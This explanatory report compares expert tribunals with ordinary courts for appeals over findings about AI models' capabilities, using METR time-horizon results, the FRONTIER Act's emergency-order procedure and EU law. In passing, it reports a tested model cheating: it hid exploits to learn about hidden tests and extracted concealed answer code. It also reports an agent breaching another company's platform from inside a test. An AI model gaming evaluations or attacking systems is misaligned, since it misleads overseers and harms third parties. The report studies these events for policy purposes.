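# Specialized expert tribunals or ordinary courts for appeals over AI capability findings

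## What is in dispute when a finding about an AI model's capability is appealed?

Governments that want to regulate only the most advanced AI models can define them by what they can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a legal duty or restriction when an AI model reaches it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained several. It covered models that could substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception.

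The other common method is to count the computing power used in training. The same order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and under the EU's AI Act regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the trade-off between compute and capability thresholds. Anyone with the records can check a compute figure, but compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms let developers build very capable models below the threshold. A capability threshold tracks risk more closely, but it is much harder to prove that a model meets it. The May 2024 version of California's bill SB 1047 used both methods, adding to its compute threshold any model that developers could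 reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained on 10²⁶ operations. The final version, which Governor Newsom vetoed, replaced this performance test with a $100 million cost test.

A capability determination is an official finding that a particular model has, or has not, reached a capability threshold. Few exist so far. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 lets companies volunteer models for government testing of their "advanced cyber capabilities", which is used to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Most capability findings still come from the companies themselves. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework and that GPT-6.2 Sol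 does not. People already dispute such private judgments. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the testing nonprofit METR, compared a METR report with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reproduces her comment.

An appeal asks a second body to examine a decision and confirm, change or cancel it. American lawyers usually call the step from an agency to a court "judicial review", and keep "appeal" for the step from one court to a higher one or for a review inside the agency. This report uses "appeal" for all of these. The developer is the most likely to appeal, since the restriction falls on it. A rival company or a public-interest group might also want to contest a finding that a model falls below the capability threshold,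 if the law allows it.

### Narrow dockets and trained judges

A generalist court, such as a US district court or the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, hears cases on all subjects. The law limits a specialized court to certain subjects and often gives it exclusive jurisdiction, meaning that no other court may hear that type of case. An expert tribunal also decides cases, but its members are chosen partly for their technical training. A binding expert panel is a group of scientists or practitioners who only answer a technical question, and the agency or court must accept their answer.

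A court can be specialized without having judges who are experts in its subject. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears almost nothing but government requests for surveillance, yet its judges are ordinary federal district judges who take turns there. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit hears the country's patent appeals, but no statute requires its judges to have studied science or engineering. By contrast, judges on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US patent office, must by statute have scientific ability as well as legal knowledge.

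A narrow docket lets judges learn from hearing similar cases repeatedly and gives litigants one consistent line of rulings. Technical training lets judges follow the statistics from their first case. This difference could matter a good deal for appeals over AI capability, because judges on a new court that heard only four or five a year would learn slowly unless they already had technical training.

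### How closely the second body looks

Lawyers call the degree of scrutiny the standard of review. For US agencies the usual standards come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence, dealt with the serious objections and gave reasons that connect the evidence to the result, not whether it reached the best answer. The judge normally works from the file the agency had. Under substantial-evidence review, which mostly governs findings made after a formal hearing, the judge asks whether a reasonable person could have reached the finding on the record as a whole. Many judges see little difference between these two tests on questions of fact. In a fresh decision (*de novo* review), the second body decides for itself without deferring to the first. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*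 (2024), in which the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* deference, US courts no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means.

The standard of review largely determines how much technical skill the appeal body needs. A judge who reviews an agency's reasons has to understand them well enough to notice a flaw, which is hard enough that US courts have developed doctrine on technical evidence. A judge who decides the matter afresh has to answer the technical question correctly. A proposal for an expert tribunal is therefore often a proposal to change the standard as well, and anyone who favours one without the other should explain why.

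The remedy also differs. A court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate usually sends the matter back to the agency, which may then reach the same result with better reasons. A developer can therefore win that kind of appeal and still have its model found to be over the threshold.

### A permit at 40 hours

Suppose Congress required a permit to use any model whose 50% time horizon exceeds 40 hours. No such law exists, and the June 2026 order expressly states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or permits for new models, as a briefing on the legal site Mondaq notes.

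A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time skilled humans need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% version. The name misleads people because the hours are a human's. A 40-hour horizon does not mean that the model runs for 40 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, and the model may need far fewer.

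METR first estimates how long a human expert takes over each task in a large set, mostly software tasks. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve of success against task length, a procedure that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve has two parameters for each model: *h*, the horizon itself, and β, which governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Turned round, as METR (2026) gives it in a March note on its modelling assumptions, the horizon at success rate *p* is

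*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

At *p* = 50% this is *h*. At 80% it is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β were 1, a model exactly on the 40-hour line would have an 80% horizon of ten hours. A legislature's choice to write "50%" into the law would therefore matter a great deal.

Suppose the agency has to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, needs a permit. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and published the results on June 26. The testers caught it cheating more often than any public model they had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, in order to score better. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depends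 heavily on how the testers treat the cheating attempts.

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Permit at 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

The model did the same things in every row. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. A nonprofit can decline to give a number more easily than an agency that has to apply a numerical threshold, and whichever number the agency gives, somebody has grounds to appeal. That appeal would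 involve four separate disputes.

### What do the statute's words mean?

The phrase "exceeds 40 hours" has to be interpreted before anyone can apply it. It could refer to the best single estimate or to the bottom of the confidence interval. Under the second reading, the government would have to be nearly certain before it demanded a permit, and GPT-5.6 Sol would not need one on either of the treatments that have an interval. The phrase could also refer to METR's set of tasks or to any reasonable set. Somebody also has to decide whether "the model" is the final version or the "railfree" version, both of which OpenAI gave METR, and whether a model that copied out a hidden answer "completed" the task.

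These questions call for legal training because the answers depend on the statute's text and purpose and on how courts have read similar phrases. After *Loper Bright*, a court would answer them without deferring to the agency. Congress can narrow them in advance by giving the agency authority to fill in the details. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes statutes that set a general definition and leave the agency to write a more exact one, which it can update far more quickly than Congress can amend an act. If the permit law directed the agency to choose the test and the confidence level, the legal question on appeal would mostly be whether the agency had stayed within that authority.

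### What did the test measure?

Judging this dispute takes a good deal of technical training. METR (2026) disclosed in January, when it released the version of the test that GPT-5.6 Sol later took, that it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other times are estimates. A 40-hour threshold falls among those tasks, so a developer's lawyers would challenge the estimates first. They would also find that until March 3, 2026, METR had mistakenly fitted its curves with an extra penalty term, so the published horizons were not the best-fitting ones. To its credit, METR found and corrected the error itself, but the correction would have changed a figure used to decide a permit.

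The kind of task tested can also be disputed. METR's original set consisted of tasks that a program can check. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), instead measured agents on the company's own research work. In October, they succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On that mixture, the 50% horizon would be a few hours at most. Yet *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks in METR's updated set that take a person about a work week, which is roughly the 40-hour line.

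Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes this gap as proof that METR's horizon describes performance on benchmarks and badly overstates what models do at work. The two do differ widely, but that doesn't mean a regulator should use the lower figure. A law against automated cyberattacks, for example, might concern tasks in which success is easy to check. METR has also begun to test work in which success is harder to check, and the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes the warning that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

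When outside groups tested GPT-6.2 Astra on biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. OpenAI's own tests, by Mowshowitz's reading, showed very little progress since the previous model. Technical training would let a judge see why these results differ, but it would not guarantee that the judge agreed with another expert.

### Was the scoring rule sound?

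Each scoring method in the table can be reasonably defended. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to show what work the model can do, since stealing the answer is not doing the work. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting the attempts as successes gives an implausibly high figure for useful work, though a safety regulator may reasonably reply that breaking into a hidden test suite is itself a worrying skill. Leaving the attempts out sounds neutral but does the most statistical damage, because it removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. As a result, the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

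A statistician can explain all of that, and a judge without help might not see it. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions may influence how often a model cheats, so an expert could also propose resolving the dispute with a rerun that uses better instructions. But a statistician cannot settle which rule is right, because that depends on what Congress wanted the measurement for, and the parties have to return to the statute for that.

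Part of the dispute is whether the agency published its scoring rule before the test and applied the same rule to every company, which a judge can decide without mathematics. If the agency switched from the first row to the second after it saw the result, and gave no reason, a generalist judge could set the finding aside under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

### How much risk is acceptable while nobody is sure?

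Suppose the experts' best assessment is a probability, *q*, that the model's true horizon is over 40 hours. Let *L* be the harm from letting such a model run without a permit, and *C* the harm from requiring a permit for a model that did not need one. Requiring the permit has the lower expected harm when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, which means *q* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *C*, the agency should require a permit when *q* is above 10%. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%.

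If METR's intervals are read loosely as probabilities, *q* is around 2 or 3% when cheating counts as failure and more than half when the testers leave the cheating out. Experts can argue usefully about *q*, and about how much damage an over-the-line model might do. But expertise in law or machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much money it is worth losing to product delays for a given reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. In a democracy, that decision normally falls to elected legislators or to officials who answer to them, and they can write an answer into the law. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would do this by defining acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

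A scoring rule can include an unstated judgment about how much risk is acceptable. An agency that counts cheating as failure will miss more dangerous models and burden fewer harmless ones, and it can present this as a technical choice. An expert tribunal that overturned the rule would be changing the country's tolerance for risk, perhaps without noticing. Much of the case for technically trained judges therefore depends on whether anyone can separate technical disputes from disputes about acceptable risk in a real appeal and send each to the right people.

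### What to ask of any appeal body

Four criteria apply to every candidate. The first is competence, which has to include both legal and technical skill, as the 40-hour example shows.

The second is independence, or freedom from capture. A decision-maker is captured when it consistently favors a group it deals with often, whether an industry or the government. The question arises with METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams for its post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but it also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the exercise should not be mistaken for formal oversight. Companies decide what access outside testers get, and critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked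 out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that an organization in that position can act as a check on those companies.

The third issue is openness, or whether outsiders can see the evidence and the reasons. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An appeal body would face a harder version of this problem, because it would have to choose between publishing trade secrets and issuing a ruling that the public cannot check.

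The fourth is acceptance, meaning whether the losing side complies and the public regards the result as legitimate. Acceptance depends on openness. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones dismissed the Anthropic report as "missing too much", and Cotra, of METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more concrete evidence.

The speed of AI progress limits what any court or tribunal can do on all four. Faisal relays a report by The Information that the frontier time horizon on METR's updated set of tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the horizon would double more than three times during a year-long appeal, from 40 hours at filing, for example, to about 400 hours at the ruling. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Calling outside experts, opening the file to the public and hearing every affected party all delay the ruling, which makes it less useful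 to the people waiting for it.

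## Where would such an appeal go under current law and pending bills?

Congress has not written a capability threshold into law, so no statute names a body to hear an appeal over one. If a federal agency restricted a model today under an existing power, the developer would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, in Washington, D.C., or in its home district. A generalist judge would review the agency's record under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

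The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review only final agency action, which generally means a decision that changes somebody's legal rights or duties. Under the June 2026 executive order, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. If an official then labels the model a "covered frontier model", a court may be unable to review the label, because the scheme is voluntary and the label may not change the developer's rights or duties. Export controls are even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions, so a developer challenging export restrictions on its model would have to argue that the department had violated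 the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

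The bill defines a frontier model by compute, at more than 10²⁶ operations, and contains no capability threshold, but the finding that triggers an emergency order is still largely about capability. The text before the House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending".

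A developer could reply that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards block the dangerous use, or that the same information is already public in substantially similar form. It would gain less by arguing that the model does more good than harm, because the bill uses that comparison as the benchmark for outside audits but not in the test for an emergency order.

Those auditors would refer some cases to the Secretary. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire a licensed "independent verification organization", a private body that assesses its safety work. If that organization finds that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter.

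The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing that the risk is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect when the department serves it. The developer then has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The Secretary may designate a hearing officer to conduct the hearing, but the bill leaves the decision with the Secretary.

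A provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. While it is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires a full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary may renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

The timeline below assumes that the developer and the Secretary each use all the time allowed, that the Secretary issues a final order with the hearing decision, and that the developer sues the same day.

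| Day | Event | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The department serves the provisional order, which takes effect | Hear constitutional claims only |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing | Hear constitutional claims only |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision; the final order replaces the provisional one | Review both orders |
| 50 | Last day for the court to set a schedule | Review both orders |
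| 130 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | Review the renewal as a new final order |
| 220 | A first renewal of full length lapses | Review any further renewal |

These deadlines give the developer some protection. If it has applied for a hearing and the Secretary does not decide in time, the Secretary cannot issue a final order, and the provisional order still lapses on day 45. The Secretary cannot then serve another one without materially different facts. A developer may also apply at any time to have an order rescinded, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

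The same deadlines leave a gap in judicial review. No court may review a provisional order until a final order follows it, except on a constitutional claim. A Secretary could therefore take a model off the market for six weeks, let the order lapse, and never have to defend the finding before a judge. Another clause lets developers sue over restrictions that officials impose outside section 8's procedures, and a lawyer might try to use it against a provisional order that skipped a required step. That would probably fail, because constitutional claims are the only exception to the ban on reviewing provisional orders.

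A developer that never asked for a hearing could reach court sooner, since the Secretary may issue the final order as soon as the 10 days have run out. But the Secretary controls that timing, and the developer would give up the hearing's most useful benefit, access to all the information on which the Secretary relied. The Secretary also bears the burden at the hearing of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules on suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the Secretary and the courts read it the same way here, the government could win with evidence well short of showing that the danger is more likely than not.

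### Where technical expertise enters

Section 8 brings in technical expertise before the appeal. If the Secretary "has published methods bearing on the finding", the department must prepare a technical assessment that applies those methods to the model and attach it to the final order. Published methods would help both sides in a scoring dispute like the one over GPT-5.6 Sol, because they would fix the rule in advance. However, section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them the department has no duty to prepare an assessment. A provisional order does not need an assessment even if the Secretary has published methods.

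The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would write the act's rules and license the auditors. The Secretary appoints this official and may act against the official's advice, and the bill sets no technical qualifications for the post.

Section 8 does not require the hearing officer to have technical training or to be an administrative law judge, a type of agency judge whom federal law partly shields from pressure by the agency. It also does not call for a decision "on the record", the phrase that usually leads to the use of such judges. The bill does require expertise in auditing. The outside firms that check each year whether a large developer is following its own safety framework must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier-model safety. Applicants for an auditor's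 license must list their staff's technical qualifications, and expert panels on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking those licenses. The bill does not provide for experts when a developer contests an order that shuts down its model.

The Secretary could choose a statistician or a machine-learning researcher as hearing officer, but even an expert would have to fit the hearing, any rerun of disputed tests, and the decision into the 30 days.

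### What the court could do

The federal district court in Washington, D.C., would have exclusive jurisdiction over challenges to emergency orders. It could set an order aside only if it found the order arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A party that lost would have 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The district court would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. Both courts would have to move as fast as possible, but neither would have a deadline for its ruling.

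The order would stay in force during the appeal unless the court paused it. A judge can ordinarily pause an agency's order if the challenger will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Section 8 says the court may "stay" a final order, or set it aside, "only if the court determines" that the order is unlawful. Read literally, this means a judge with serious doubts about the evidence could not pause the order for a few weeks to look into them. Judges might resist that reading, since it would defeat much of the purpose of a stay.

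Suppose the district court rules 60 days after the developer sues, which would be quick for a case with a large technical file. That is day 100 on the timeline, and the time to appeal runs out on day 130, when the order lapses. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order has expired. They make an exception for disputes that are too short to litigate fully and likely to recur, and a renewal would give the developer a new order to challenge. Still, many orders could expire without a ruling from the D.C. Circuit.

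The case could still matter after the developer moved on to a newer model. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an emergency order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on its outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often build new models from old ones, so a disputed finding about one model could restrict its successors.

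A developer would have to comply with the order or challenge it directly, under the deferential standard. It could not wait to contest the order's validity until the government sues to enforce it, because the court in that suit may not re-examine whether a final order was valid. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

The district court would remain a generalist court even with exclusive jurisdiction. It has 15 authorized judgeships, and its judges would keep all their other cases. If the Secretary issued two contested orders a year and the court spread them evenly, each judge would hear one about every seven or eight years. The D.C. Circuit could still develop consistent rulings on legal questions, such as the meaning of "impending" and "materially contribute." But neither court would hear enough of these cases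 for its judges to learn how to read a capability evaluation.

### The November revision

The bill's text may change before Congress acts on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. On November 19 she released a new section-by-section summary, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The full text was still not out on November 29, when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the main change. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in certain areas, while the new version would let stricter state laws stand.

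According to Lau and colleagues, Politico also describes broader incident reporting and new audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems. None of these accounts mentions a change to the hearing or court review. The July provisions remain the latest published wording on appeals, though the unreleased text could replace them.

Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create some openings for legislation but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

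### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same two members released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's requirements for frontier models, which concerned transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations. A dispute over one of these company duties would usually be about whether a company had published or reported what it should have, and a judge can often settle that without deciding how capable a model is.

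Trahan's office said the two members spent seven weeks on comments from interested groups before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to the copy of her announcement on Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he said it still had flaws he would like to see fixed. The announcement does not quote him on section 8's appeal provisions.

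The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes these terms but no procedure for appeals. If the final text contained none, developers would have to rely on the Administrative Procedure Act.

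Appeals under the Kill Switch Act would probably involve less forecasting than appeals under section 8, because the department acts after something has happened. But the bill counts only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to provoke dangerous behavior under controlled conditions, and that line is hard to draw. Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face in an attack that began inside one of OpenAI's own tests. A judge in such a case would have to decide whether an incident that starts in a test and ends on another company's servers happened "outside" the test. This is a question of statutory interpretation, but the judge would need a clear account of how the test worked to answer it.

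The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on November 10, comes closer to a permit system. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, though they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk reports no appeal procedure in this bill either. A developer that objected to a recommendation would be contesting an intelligence agency's judgment, and some of the evidence would probably be classified.

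The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy run the testing. Developers would have to take part in an evaluation program before deploying an advanced system, and those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's main provisions set out what the program should test and do not create a special route of appeal.

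### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that do not depend on an official finding about a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of state law the bill would displace. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and each state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

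No state agency issues capability determinations, so a developer has none to appeal. The dispute would begin when an attorney general sued a company, for example for ignoring its own framework after a model crossed a risk threshold the company had set. The attorney general would have to prove this in a state trial court, probably with expert witnesses on both sides, and the court would decide the facts itself, with no agency finding to defer to. An ordinary state judge could therefore face a harder technical task than the federal judge under section 8. If Trahan's November version became law and the stricter state statutes survived, both kinds of case could arise from the same model.

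### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, already in force, lets providers contest a model's classification. Under Article 52, a provider whose general-purpose model meets the "high impact capabilities" test, which regulators presume above 10²⁵ operations, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. With its notification, the provider may argue that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk, which brings extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

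The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The criteria include the model's benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed and objective reasons that arose after the decision. As under section 8, the appeal goes to the same body that made the finding, but the provider must wait longer to begin it than the whole American timeline up to the end of the first final order.

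The next step is the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The company has two months to file. The decision stays in force during the case, although the court can suspend it if urgent. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. EU judges give the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion, as the Court of Justice explained in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005).

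The EU's Digital Markets Act offers a close parallel for how such an appeal might go. It also uses numerical thresholds to presume that a company is a "gatekeeper", and it lets the company rebut the presumption with sufficiently substantiated arguments. The Commission rejected such arguments from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which went to the General Court in November 2023. The court refused to suspend the designation and, in July 2024, rejected the challenge. Even under a faster procedure than usual, the case took eight months, about twice as long as the initial 90-day order and the steps before it would last under section 8.

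Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. But they can only annul the classification or leave it in place. Judges therefore have more power over the size of a fine than over whether the model is dangerous, even though judging the danger takes more technical skill.

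Article 257 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union would allow a specialized court for such cases, attached to the General Court. The EU has used this power once, to create a tribunal for disputes between its institutions and their staff. That tribunal opened in 2005 and closed in 2016, when its cases moved back to the General Court.

### Proposals for an AI tribunal

Few people have proposed a specialized tribunal for AI capability disputes. One early attempt was a 2024 model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed. The bill proposed a federal agency to issue permits for the most advanced AI systems and included provisions for appeals. The main bills now before Congress take a more familiar approach. An official decides and, where the bill deals with appeals at all, a generalist court reviews the decision.

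Such proposals may be scarce because there have been so few capability determinations that hardly any company has lost one and sought a better forum. Much of the debate in Washington has been about whether federal law should override state law, which is also the part of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan's November summary changed most visibly. Without creating a tribunal, Congress could require section 8's hearing officer to have technical training, or to sit with someone who has it, and leave the rest of the procedure as it is.

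## How do ordinary courts decide technical disputes?

Congress has usually sent challenges to agencies' technical findings to judges trained as lawyers, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Those judges have argued for fifty years about how much science they need to learn. The best-known exchange comes from *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1976.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over several years. The Clean Air Act let it act against a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and Ethyl, which made lead additives, argued that the agency had not shown this. People also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so nobody could prove how much harm exhaust fumes did by themselves. A three-judge panel set the rules aside by two votes to one, but the full court upheld them, five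 to four.

Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, read "endanger" to cover a risk of harm as well as proven harm. The more serious the harm, the less likely it had to be before the agency could act. The expected-harm formula for the 40-hour permit uses much the same idea, which Wright reached by reading the statute, without relying on toxicology. But he then worked through the lead studies to check that they supported the agency, and two judges who voted with him disagreed with each other about whether he should have.

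Chief Judge David Bazelon warned that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate" judges was "dangerously unreliable". In an earlier case about car emissions, he had admitted that "I do not know enough about dynamometer extrapolations" to say whether the government's statistics were valid. He wanted judges to concentrate on procedure, making sure that the agency disclosed its data, gave critics a real chance to challenge it, answered them, and acknowledged where it had made a policy choice. Scientists, legislators and the public could then judge the substance.

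Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to review the substance of agency decisions too, and that a judge can't tell whether an agency acted reasonably without understanding what it did. In his view, judges had to learn whatever technical background a case required but should not decide the scientific question themselves.

The car emissions case, *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), offers some support to both Leventhal and Bazelon. The EPA had refused to give carmakers an extra year to meet new standards, although only one car had run 50,000 miles and met them. The agency adjusted the manufacturers' test results and predicted from them that other cars would comply. Leventhal, writing for the court, found that the agency had not shown its method to be reliable, and sent the matter back. The agency then granted the delay. Leventhal could see that the prediction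 depended on the adjustments without redoing the calculations, just as a careful judge could see how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score depends on the treatment of cheating. But he also compared the harm of wrongly refusing the delay with the harm of wrongly granting it, which is a judgment about acceptable risk, and Bazelon feared that judges who studied the science would begin making such judgments.

In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), a nuclear power case, the Supreme Court reversed one of Bazelon's opinions and ruled out the most ambitious version of his approach. It held that courts may not require agencies to use more procedures than the law demands. Congress could give a developer the right to cross-examine the people who tested its model, but without such a statute, even a judge who thinks cross-examination would help usually cannot order it.

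### Predictions about things nobody has seen

Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 still govern most court review of agencies' technical decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Court reviewed the highway safety agency's decision to cancel a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency doubted that the rule would save many lives because carmakers planned to install automatic belts in nearly all cars, and owners could easily detach most of them. The Court set the cancellation aside because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

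Under Justice Byron White's opinion, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence, or reaches a result too implausible to attribute to expertise. Lawyers call a court's check for these faults "hard-look" review. White also rejected the argument that uncertainty alone justified the agency's decision, and required the agency to explain what the evidence showed and why it led to that choice.

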